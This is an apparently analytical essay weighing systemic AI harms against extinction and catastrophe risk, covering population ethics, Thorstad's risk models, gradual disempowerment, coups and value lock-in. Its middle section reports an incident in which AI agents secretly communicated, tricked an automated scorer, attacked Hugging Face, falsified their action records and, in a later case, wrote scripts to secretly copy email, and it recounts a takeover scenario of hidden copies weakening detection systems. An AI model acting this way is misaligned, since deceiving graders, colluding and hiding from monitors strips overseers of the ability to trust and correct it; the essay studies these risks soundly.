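The ranking also depends on whether people who don't yet exist count. In an invented example, one measure reduces present harms by the equivalent of 20,000 deaths, and another lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, which saves an expected 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. If only living people count, the measure against present harms ranks first.

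Curran cites an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, which they call very conservative, that at least 100 trillion people are still to come. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would then protect another 100 million lives in expectation, and on a fully aggregative view it would easily rank first, even with prioritarian weighting. If that weighting takes the square root of each person's wellbeing, each additional life at a wellbeing of 49 adds 7 to the total, as much as raising seven poor people from 4 to 9.

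Future people make less difference on limited aggregation. Curran assumes that they have the same kind of claims as people alive today, but each claim is still only one chance in a million, however many people hold one. Heikkinen adds that being brought into existence, if it is a benefit at all, is probably a smaller one than escaping extreme poverty. He allows that the claims of merely possible people count, but thinks the claims of the very poor are stronger.

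Future generations matter much less when comparing systemic harms with a catastrophe that most people survive. A pandemic that killed 20 million people would mainly harm those who died and those who loved them, and almost all of them are alive now. Someone who ranks inequality above such a pandemic for the sake of the living still needs to know roughly whether each person's risk from the pandemic is closer to one in a hundred or one in a million, and how much of that risk a government could remove.

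## The case for putting catastrophe first

People who hold the *catastrophe-first view* think that preventing extinction or mass-casualty events should take priority over reducing systemic harms, though few of them consider those harms unimportant. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, calls the pair "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". Like them, the group wants transparency rules, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. The two sides disagree when a measure against one danger makes another worse. In those cases, AI Futures Project would give great weight to the possibility that advanced AI is the hardest challenge humanity has ever faced, mainly because it expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years.

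The case rests on four claims, which writers often don't separate. Extinction would kill everyone now alive, it would prevent all later lives, and nobody would be left to learn from it. Governments also already have institutions that deal with jobs, markets and the media, but few that deal with AI escaping control. Only the claim about later lives depends on valuing future generations, so someone who doesn't value them can accept the other three.

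### Everyone now alive

Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people, roughly a hundred times as many as the 1918 influenza pandemic. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses this loss in *The Precipice* (2020) before he turns to the future, and people with ordinary ethical views can see why it matters.

The argument that extinction would affect everyone is less decisive than it sounds, because a systemic harm can also affect everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI made pay, news and public services permanently worse and so reduced each living person's remaining wellbeing by 1%. A 1% chance of extinction would cause the same expected loss per person, so someone who counts only the living and compares expected losses would rank the two equally. But most systemic harms are narrower. If one person in 20 lost a tenth of their remaining wellbeing, the average loss would be 0.05 × 0.1,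 or 0.5%, and a 1% chance of extinction would be twice as bad.

The argument from scale is much weaker for catastrophes that most people survive. A pandemic that kills 20 million people kills one person in 400, so calling it "catastrophic" shouldn't give it the same weight as extinction.

### Everyone who might come later

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the 99% war was greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because survivors of the 99% war could rebuild, and civilisation might last vastly longer than it has so far. If only the deaths of people alive at the time count, the first difference is greater. Today the 99% war would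 kill 7.92 billion people, and killing the rest would add 80 million.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that Earth has room for at least 10^16 more lives of normal length if it stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation (10^16 × 10^−8). On these figures, almost any reduction in extinction risk matters more than preventing almost any systemic harm.

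David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes the size of these stakes while allowing that future people count. His *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) starts with a simple model. Let *v* be the value of one century of human life and *r* the chance of extinction in each century. Humanity survives the first *i* centuries with probability (1 − *r*)^*i*, so the expected value of the future is

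V = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If *r* is 20%, V is only 4*v*, or four centuries' worth of human life. Now suppose that a programme removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and changes nothing later. Surviving this century is worth *v*/*r*, which includes this century and everything expected after it. The programme raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, so its value is

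*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

The risk *r* cancels out, so eliminating this century's risk altogether is worth one century of human life, and eliminating a tenth of it is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. A higher risk means there is more to remove but a shorter expected future to protect, and the two effects offset each other exactly. With an illustrative 10 billion lives per century and a constant 20% risk, Bostrom's reduction of a millionth of a percentage point is worth 500 lives instead of 100 million.

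Thorstad raises related objections in *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2023). Bostrom's calculation uses a single figure for the risk over a billion years, but that period contains ten million centuries, and people acting now mostly affect the risk in their own. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to stay below about two in a million per century. Thorstad also objects to counting as many future people as Earth could support, since populations may well peak and then shrink.

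The usual reply is that the present is a *time of perils*. Ord, for example, thinks humanity can't keep running such high risks for many centuries, so it will either reduce them or destroy itself. The table uses invented risks for later centuries to show how much depends on this claim.

| Risk in each later century | Centuries expected if humanity survives this one, counting this one | Gain from cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% |
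|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 0.1 centuries |
| 1% | 100 | 2 centuries |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 200 centuries |

Thorstad accepts that a steep and lasting fall in risk would make the stakes very large again, but he doubts the reasons people give for expecting one. Settling other planets would help against an asteroid, but much less clearly against a hostile AI that could follow. The best reason to expect such a fall may be AI itself, since a superintelligent system that did what people wanted might protect them indefinitely. But someone who holds the normal-technology view has no reason to accept this argument, which requires AI to be powerful enough both to end humanity and to make it almost perfectly safe.

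Defenders can also argue that their case doesn't require confidence in a safe future. Someone who gives a 1% chance to the safest future in the table and 99% to the constant 20% risk should expect the programme to gain 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 200, or about 2.1 centuries. That is 21 times the gain under constant risk, and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely safe future. This argument will persuade only people who are willing to base a decision on a small chance of an enormous outcome.

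Thorstad's objections most weaken the claim that any extinction risk, however small, outranks everything else. In his simplest model, using the same round figure, a programme that removed a tenth of this century's risk would still be worth about a billion lives. The argument based on people alive today doesn't use his model.

### No second chance

People make most technologies safer by studying failures, as engineers do after an aircraft crash. Bostrom has long argued that this method can't work for existential risks, because nobody would be left to apply the lesson. The AI Futures Project similarly wants to be ready for a world with "exactly one chance to handle the biggest risk of all". This argument holds even if only living people count, but it concerns when to act more than how bad the outcome would be. It also depends on no earlier, survivable failure teaching people enough.

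The Hugging Face incident is the best available test of that assumption. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had discovered a way to exchange messages during tests in which each should have worked alone. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They cooperated on ways to trick the automated scorer, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how that scorer worked. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated.

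The records were too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI tools that it calls often unreliable. Its data was also missing a small part of the activity. The broad picture still seems solid. OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 471* that the scariest part was the communication and selflessness among the agents, and that his worry about people losing a conflict with machines "just went up a lot".

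In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, writes in a personal capacity that the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating publicly known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In the scenario she fears, agents first keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. The group then recruits newer models and weakens the systems meant to detect it. As the company hands over more of its work to the agents, they gain control of the company and its future models, and eventually of governments and armies that depend on those models. She thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months.

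"More than halfway" is an impression, and the later steps on this path are conjecture. Cotra's point about concealment is better supported. The agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer, but people also read the records they learned to falsify. The agents weren't trying very hard to hide their behavior from people, and she thinks they easily could have hidden it. Later agents might do so, and she isn't sure that anyone will get such a clear warning again.

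Kapoor and Narayanan reply that people noticed the agents' behaviour before it did much harm, and reacted fiercely. According to the Indian Express's account of their view, the agents were also still working on tasks OpenAI had given them, people could intervene, and there is little evidence so far that the agents had lasting goals of their own. The newspaper also cites the Cambridge researcher Eryk Salvaggio, who warns that words like "scheming" and "rogue" can imply intentions that the behaviour doesn't establish. On this account, the case for slowing down AI would be strong only if agents began defeating serious attempts to control them, and OpenAI's attempt wasn't serious enough to count.

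The claim that people noticed needs qualification. The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems only on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* also cites the delay, in response to people who dismissed the attack as a marketing stunt. Noticing a week late was early enough because these agents could do little further damage, but it might not be if agents used the week to hide.

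The fierce reaction has also achieved less than it might seem. Rob Wiblin of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours says the attack and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support for action in the US Congress. After the November 2026 elections, he still guessed that overriding a presidential veto on strong AI rules would take another event at least as shocking. Incidents have continued. On 18 November, Hindustan Times reports, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts, which it never ran, to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspected this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text, but wasn't sure.

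Even if people heed a warning, the safeguards they adopt may stop working as AI improves. AI Futures Project accepts that monitoring and restricting agents is valuable while they are close to human ability, but it doubts that these measures can contain a far more capable system. It compares the problem to that of a spy agency, which needs good computer security but must also worry about whether its own staff are working for the enemy. The group adds that using one AI to defend against another fails if both are misaligned, since they might cooperate.

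The incident therefore counts against the strictest version of the no-second-chance argument, because AI agents broke out of a test and everyone survived to study it. The last survivable failure may still look much like the ones before it, but this worry is serious only if agents' ability to hide improves faster than people's ability to catch them. One incident can't show how quickly either ability is improving.

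### Few institutions for loss of control

Governments already have unemployment insurance, labour statistics, tax policy and courts that hear claims against employers to help them deal with threats to jobs. Competition authorities can act against monopolies, and election officials and libel courts deal with some falsehoods. These institutions often work badly, but they have staff, budgets and legal powers. Few of them have comparable powers over loss of control, which a UN scientific panel quoted by Hindustan Times defines as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

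METR's investigation at OpenAI shows how much outside scrutiny depends on a company's cooperation. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, at the company's invitation. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. It was unusually generous in sharing over a thousand complete transcripts, and METR praised it for that, but another company could have refused. After a plane crash in the United States, by contrast, a public agency investigates and has the legal power to demand evidence.

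Others have drawn the same conclusion from the incident. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the attack exposes a huge blind spot in AI policy (Toner 2026, *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*). METR wants independent investigators to trace serious misbehaviour to its causes, including any training that may have encouraged it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A full inquiry could take weeks or months. Wiblin suggests that Congress should make companies say under oath which models they are training and how much computing power they are using, facts that a regulator would normally have from the start.

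This argument holds even if only people alive today count. It doesn't depend on extinction either, since an agency that investigated small losses of control would be useful even if none ever became large. The argument shows where an extra official might be most useful, but not that loss of control is the worse danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of car crashes with social media implies that existing institutions are worst at handling harms with no obvious culprit. A country can have a labour ministry without anyone protecting workers' share of income, which has fallen for years. Someone could therefore accept that fewer institutions deal with loss of control and still think the existing ones need the money more. The Hugging Face attack only partly fits the comparison, because the inquiry depended on the culprit's cooperation.

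Petra Molnar, a lawyer at York University's Refugee Law Lab, told The Indian Express that if only the companies can understand a technology, only they can credibly say what its risks are. In her view, they present AI as autonomous when a harm is spectacular and as a tool when it is mundane, and both descriptions shift responsibility away from them. A public investigator with its own experts would address much of her concern, but an institution that relied on the companies for expertise would make the problem worse.

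### Setting aside "speculative" risks

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for ranking misalignment lower also relies on calling it speculative, a label AI Futures Project disputes. Kapoor and Narayanan's original essay defines a speculative risk as one that research might show to be zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and better measurements settled the question. They don't consider nuclear war speculative, because the uncertainty lies mostly in how events will unfold, and further observation is unlikely to remove it.

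AI Futures Project replies that the distinction doesn't separate AI from nuclear war. Somebody with perfect foreknowledge would put nuclear war at 0% or 100% too, and forecasters have no agreed figure for it either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once disagreed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. AI Futures Project admits that AI is harder to forecast, but calls this a difference of degree.

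AI Futures Project also argues that setting speculative risks aside would be a mistake even if the category made sense. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. Some people extrapolated its growth in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. Others noted that this required unproven assumptions, such as the virus spreading equally well outside China, and trusted that the world seldom changes quickly. The second group was wrong, and waiting for proof did harm. AI Futures Project concedes that other scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, but argues that people who are very uncertain shouldn't act as if they were certain of safety.

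Part of this criticism targets an interpretation of Narayanan and Kapoor's position. AI Futures Project acknowledges that Narayanan and Kapoor don't explicitly recommend ignoring speculative risks, and the pair could reply that the right response is more research. The examples also differ, since pandemics had happened many times before 2020 and an AI takeover never has.

But the critics are right that harms shouldn't be ranked by whether they are "speculative." The word describes a kind of uncertainty, not how likely a harm is. An impact by the asteroid YR4 was speculative, and astronomers responded to the 2% chance by watching it more closely. AI Futures Project adds that the label also fits lost trust, in which case it is no reason to rank misalignment lower.

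Narayanan and Kapoor give another reason for looking less far ahead. They say that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but that trying to predict electricity would have been futile. AI Futures Project reads this as a reason to postpone work on dangers that may be decades away, and lists problems that earlier generations postponed, including climate change, public debt, antibiotic resistance and unaffordable housing. It agrees that distant risks are harder to foresee and prevent. But a crisis in 50 years would affect today's children, so the case for preparing doesn't depend on giving weight to trillions of possible people.

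Antibiotic resistance is perhaps the most useful of these examples, because doctors could have prescribed more carefully without knowing which bacteria would become dangerous. Some AI precautions, such as incident reports and whistleblower protection, would likewise help whatever the systems of 2075 look like. Detailed technical rules written for today's agents probably wouldn't, and Narayanan and Kapoor's point about electricity still applies to them.

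## Slow harms that may become permanent

Much of the case for putting catastrophe first depends on extinction being permanent. But some researchers think slow harms could also end in permanent loss. If so, systemic and catastrophic harms can't be clearly ranked against each other, because a systemic harm such as concentrated power may be an early stage of an existential catastrophe.

### Many small failures and one trigger

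*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. On the *decisive* route, a single abrupt event causes the catastrophe. For example, a superintelligent system might seize the world's factories and power stations to pursue a goal its makers thought harmless. On the *accumulative* route, smaller disruptions weaken society over many years, until a shock causes a collapse that nobody can reverse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor on its own.

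She illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable because of AI, collapse. People riot, governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

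None of the earlier harms would have ended civilisation by itself, but together they left it less able to cope with the blackout. This is a good reason to care about lost trust more than its direct effects suggest. In the formula for the expected loss a measure removes, Δ*p* × *L* + *p* × Δ*L*, rebuilding trust can contribute to the second term by making a catastrophe less severe, even if it doesn't make one less likely.

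Kasirzadeh's case for permanence is weaker. She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is so interconnected that a failure in one region spreads everywhere, as Covid-19 did. That explains why a collapse could be fast and global, but not why the survivors couldn't rebuild. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis in which a collapse from which civilisation never recovers has an extremely low probability. Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker version of her view, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that isn't necessarily permanent, which seems much easier to defend.

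The story also depends on someone attacking the power grids. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor give this as one difference between her concern and theirs, which is "simply about the current path of capitalism". That difference may help explain why they think systemic harms are unlikely to be existential, since inequality can rise for decades without causing a collapse.

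### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a permanent loss that could happen without an attacker or a rebellious AI. It starts from the observation that markets and governments serve people fairly well. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think the institutions' dependence on people's work may be a more important source of influence, though a less visible one.

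Companies pay wages because they need workers. Workers spend their wages, so companies make what workers want. Consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the American economy. If AI could do nearly all the work better and more cheaply, a company that kept its human staff would lose customers to one that replaced them, so even reluctant employers would have to follow. The former staff would lose their wages and, with them, most of their influence over what the economy produces. Companies and investors would also stop paying to train people for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make people even less useful.

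States depend on people in similar ways. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. It also needs soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence pushed states to become more responsive to their citizens. They also point to *rentier states*, which are funded by income such as oil revenue and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army without taxing everyone else. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position. If AI also did its policing, no officers could refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

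Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions may not correct one another. Voters could make the government restrain companies, but companies can use their money to shape laws and attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Some remedies could also backfire. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could live comfortably, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

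*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a similar path, in which AI displaces workers until they can't afford to survive. It concludes that much of the remedy would be to manage AI's spread and meet people's economic needs, a common answer to mass unemployment. According to Kulveit and colleagues, these measures would keep people alive without restoring their power.

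Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but make a shrinking share of the decisions, and most economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to get food and shelter even though the economy is booming. They consider even the milder outcome an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct its own future. Someone who cares only about how well people live might not call it a catastrophe, so whether it belongs at the top of a ranking depends partly on values.

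Whether these harms become permanent depends on whether those in power still need people. Kulveit and colleagues say that even the most cruel past systems relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. The shah's government in Iran lived largely on oil revenue rather than taxes, yet it fell in 1979 after oil workers went on strike and the army stopped defending it. The shah still needed workers and soldiers, and AI would have to replace both to remove this limit.

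It would also be hard to tell when the process had gone too far, because economic growth could look healthy throughout. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour's and capital's, and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. Labour's falling share of American income could be an early sign, but the decline began long before chatbots.

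### Whether people would resist

A common reaction to these stories is that people would notice and object. Jedlička (2026) makes a serious version of this criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes things worse and describe societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He attributes this to technological determinism, the assumption that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it.

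Jedlička emphasises that people respond to what they believe is happening. If customers believe their bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if it was sound. Similarly, workers who expect AI to replace them might strike or vote for a ban long before any AI could do their jobs. He therefore expects the path to branch, reverse or change suddenly.

This is a good reason to doubt a steady slide. Strikes and tax revolts work best while companies and governments still need people, and the fears are spreading now, while they still do. But resistance doesn't always improve matters. Kasirzadeh's account includes citizens who resist surveillance, and governments respond with more of it. Jedlička himself thinks that one of advanced AI's most consequential effects could be the social upheaval that people's expectations of it provoke. His argument makes the gradual path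 look less likely, but it doesn't show that the alternatives are safer.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about an earlier step in the argument, whether people will stop being needed. They argue that automating a task makes it cheap, so people move on to tasks nobody has automated yet, including some that don't exist today. They expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the more complex ones to people, whereas AI might do the complex ones too. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone has to know when arithmetic is useful, and AI can increasingly judge that as well.

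Someone who holds the normal-technology view can't easily cite gradual disempowerment as a reason to rank systemic harms first. That argument requires AI that can do nearly all human work, which doesn't fit the normal-technology view. Anyone who expects such AI has a reason to worry about slow harms, but also about a sudden loss of control.

### Seizing power and keeping it

The LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* argues that a small group could use AI to seize power. An ordinary coup needs officers to give orders and soldiers to carry them out, and any of them might refuse or warn the government. If AI systems did the soldiers' work and obeyed only the plotters, a dozen people might be enough. The AI would mainly need to replace the people who could stop the coup, which takes much less capability than doing every job.

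One reader commented on the post that such a coup would also make it easier for misaligned AI to take power for itself. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems with the takeover, and they couldn't easily use other people to keep those systems under control. The comment offers no evidence, but the argument seems plausible. If it is right, work to prevent coups and work to prevent loss of control would partly protect against the same event.

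Power could also become concentrated through the economy. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a future in which AI with human-level general ability concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho, an Oxford economist, complains that "malicious superintelligence and killer robots" have overshadowed such dangers, but he also calls this future a tail risk, an unlikely extreme outcome. Since an engineered pandemic is also unlikely, its low probability alone isn't a reason to rank this future above it.

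*Lock-in* would make any of these outcomes permanent. William MacAskill discusses it in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He thinks regimes and values have changed so often partly because rulers die, the next generation wants something else, and institutions drift from their founders' aims. Advanced AI might remove all of these causes of change.

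He describes how a single dominant world power could try to make its constitution last forever. The power trains an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, then gives it control over the country's robotic police and soldiers, or builds them to obey the constitution directly. It stores copies of the AI in several places so that an enemy can't destroy it by destroying one building. As newer versions learn and change, the power reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals, as if Americans could call up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to settle a dispute about their constitution. The rulers might eventually design their subjects to approve of the regime, and then they wouldn't need surveillance.

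Each step assumes technology that nobody has yet, including a reliable way to give a very capable AI exactly the goals its makers want. If no such method is possible, the rulers might lose control of the AI that enforces their rule. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, called his own discussion of this "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. That discussion drew on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who later set out a fuller case with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman. MacAskill relies on this fuller case.

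MacAskill isn't confident that lock-in will happen. He answers the objection that history has always been in flux by comparing history to a roulette ball, which moves wildly and then settles. The comparison shows that long instability can end in stability, but it gives little reason to think that human societies will ever settle. A better argument for lock-in is that AI would remove particular causes of change, and removing even some of them could make a bad regime last much longer.

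### How much permanence matters

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regime destroys 30% of everyone's wellbeing and has a 5% chance of falling each decade. On average it lasts 1/0.05 = 20 decades, or 200 years, and destroys the equivalent of 0.3 × 200 = 60 years of full wellbeing. If it never falls, it destroys 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 years' worth over a thousand years. Extinction would destroy all 1,000. The table also covers a 40-year period, roughly the remaining lifetime of people alive today, and a much longer one.

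| Years of full wellbeing lost (invented example) | Next 40 years | Next 1,000 years | Next 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime with a 5% chance of falling each decade | 11 | 60 | 60 |
| Regime that never falls | 12 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Extinction | 40 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Permanence matters a great deal to someone who counts later generations, but hardly at all to someone who counts only people alive now, because most of them would spend the rest of their lives under either regime. So people who put living victims first get little support from the idea that slow harms may become permanent, although they can still object to the 30% loss.

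Over a thousand years, extinction is about 17 times as bad as a regime that can fall and a little over three times as bad as one that can't. A permanent regime would therefore deserve more concern than extinction only if it were more than about three times as likely, assuming that equal effort could do as much about either. But a permanent regime would be worse than extinction if life under it were so miserable that it would be better not to live at all. Grey and Segerie discuss futures with vast amounts of suffering as a separate class of existential risk.

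AI can make a regime much worse without making it permanent. If surveillance cut the chance of a regime's fall from 5% to 1% a decade, the regime would last about 630 of the next 1,000 years on average and cause the loss of about 190 years of full wellbeing, more than three times the loss at 5%. A regime's irreversibility is a matter of degree, and each official or soldier replaced by a machine may increase it a little.

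Nobody knows how likely it is that AI would make a regime permanent. If the chance is 10%, and the regime otherwise has the usual 5% chance of falling, its expected harm over 10,000 years is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 3,000 = 354. About 85% of that comes from the unlikely permanent case. Someone who ranks concentrated power high for this reason is relying on a small chance of an enormous loss, which critics of the catastrophe-first view often object to.

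Extinction is irreversible for humanity, but MacAskill doubts that it would determine the far future as completely as people assume. He thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe at around 50%. That leaves about a one-in-four chance that nobody would take humanity's place, so preventing extinction could be worth some 75% less to the distant future than people assume, if the replacements were as good. These figures are guesses, and a replacement would not make the loss any smaller for the 8 billion people who died.

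### Keeping options open

People can also use irreversibility to guide a decision without comparing final losses. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that keeping an option open has a value of its own when people expect to learn more later. A simple average of the possible outcomes leaves this value out.

Suppose a dam would bring benefits worth 100 but would destroy a valley forever. The valley is worth either 40 or 140, with equal chances. Its average value is 90, so a government that had to decide now should build the dam. But suppose ten years of research would reveal the valley's true value. A government that waited would build the dam if the valley was worth 40, gaining 100, and keep the valley if it was worth 140. On average it would gain (100 + 140)/2 = 120, so waiting is better as long as the delay costs less than 20, even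 for a government that doesn't mind risk.

The same reasoning gives governments a reason to delay handing their police and armies over to AI. They can replace human officers later, but a regime with obedient machines may never allow the officers back. Governments also have a reason to delay building AI that might escape control, since they can build it later but may not be able to undo it. The contents list of Forethought's *Better Futures* puts both kinds of measure under the heading "Keeping our options open", which includes preventing autocracy after human-level AI and slowing the rapid growth of AI's abilities.

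The economists' point therefore supports caution about irreversible steps of either kind, but it doesn't rank one above the other. To rank them, we would need to know how much people would lose through each delay and how much they would learn from it. Delay can cause irreversible losses too, for instance if people die of a disease that AI would have helped to cure. Slow harms may also leave more time to learn than a sudden takeover would, which seems to favour putting catastrophe first. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right that prosperity could hide the loss of influence, the loss might become permanent before people noticed it, and the extra time wouldn't help.

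Measures meant to prevent one kind of lock-in can create another. In passages quoted in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill suggests that humanity might spend many centuries working out its values before it takes irreversible steps, and that it should prevent smaller lock-ins in the meantime. Enforcing this would require an authority strong enough to stop every government from entrenching itself, or every company from building dangerous AI, and such an authority might be very hard to remove if it went bad.

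## What probability of catastrophe the ranking implies

Comparing a harm that may be permanent with one that is only widespread requires some idea of how likely each is. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in July 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that nobody has a good enough idea in the case of AI. They still list the essay among their newsletter's foundational essays. If they are right, governments shouldn't rely on figures like Hubinger's 10%. But a ranking that treats catastrophe as unlikely also relies on a probability, even if the number is unstated.

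### Why the estimates are hard to trust

Insurers estimate the chance that a driver will crash by looking at thousands of similar drivers, a set of comparable cases that forecasters call a *reference class*. Choosing different drivers might change the estimate by 20% or so, a small enough difference for setting a premium. A poker player doesn't need past cases, because the rules of the game supply an exact model. Astronomers combine the two methods for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and they use the relation between an asteroid's size and the frequency of impacts to estimate how often much larger ones should happen.

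Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who forecast extinction from AI have neither a good reference class nor a model to work from. Some have used animal extinctions, deadly accidents or the Industrial Revolution as a reference class, but we can learn little from these about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Forecasters also have no model of technological progress and governance comparable to the physics of an asteroid impact. That leaves personal judgement, and people's estimates differ by factors of a hundred or more.

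A good track record is also weak evidence that a forecaster's estimates of rare catastrophes are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they predict. One always reports it. The other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, so she overstates a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Showing reliably that she is the worse forecaster would take about 100 million predictions under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. The first rule also gives an infinitely bad score to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report the higher end of her range. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that AI research and forecasting attract people who already expect AI to be dangerous or at least enormously powerful.

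These are good reasons to distrust any particular figure, but weaker reasons to think that the true figure is low. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom. Aryeh Englander objected in a comment on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary.

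In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor repeat the argument alongside their complaint that catastrophic misalignment is speculative, by which they mean that research might show the risk to be zero. But a speculative risk can still have a reliable probability. The 2% chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit Earth was speculative, yet it was based on observation and physics. An analyst's 10% chance of nuclear war within a decade isn't speculative in their sense, but it may be little more than an informed guess. Neither poor grounding nor the speculative label implies that a risk is small, though poor grounding is a reason not to rely on the exact number.

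### The threshold

Putting systemic harms first requires confidence that the probability of catastrophe lies below some limit, but not an exact figure. A doctoral researcher whom Marcus quoted in his newsletter recommends working out such limits first, because p(doom) matters only insofar as it affects particular decisions. Most of the national security experts surveyed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in the pursuit of global AI leadership.

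To find the limit for the ranking, suppose that a government has one sum of money to spend. Let L_s be the expected loss from systemic harms over some period and r_s the share of it that the money would remove. Let L_c be the loss if a catastrophe happens, *p* the chance that it happens in the same period, and r_c the share of that danger the money would remove. Spending on systemic harms then prevents r_s × L_s, and spending on catastrophe prevents r_c × *p* × L_c. Systemic harms come first only if

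*p* < (r_s × L_s) / (r_c × L_c).

The right-hand side is the threshold probability. As an invented example, suppose that systemic harms would be as bad as 10 million deaths. If a typical death takes away 40 years of good life, that is as bad as 400 million people each losing one year. Extinction would kill 8 billion people. If the money would remove the same share of either danger, the threshold is 10 million divided by 8 billion, or 0.125% (one in 800). If the money would remove ten times as large a share of systemic harms, the threshold is 1.25%.

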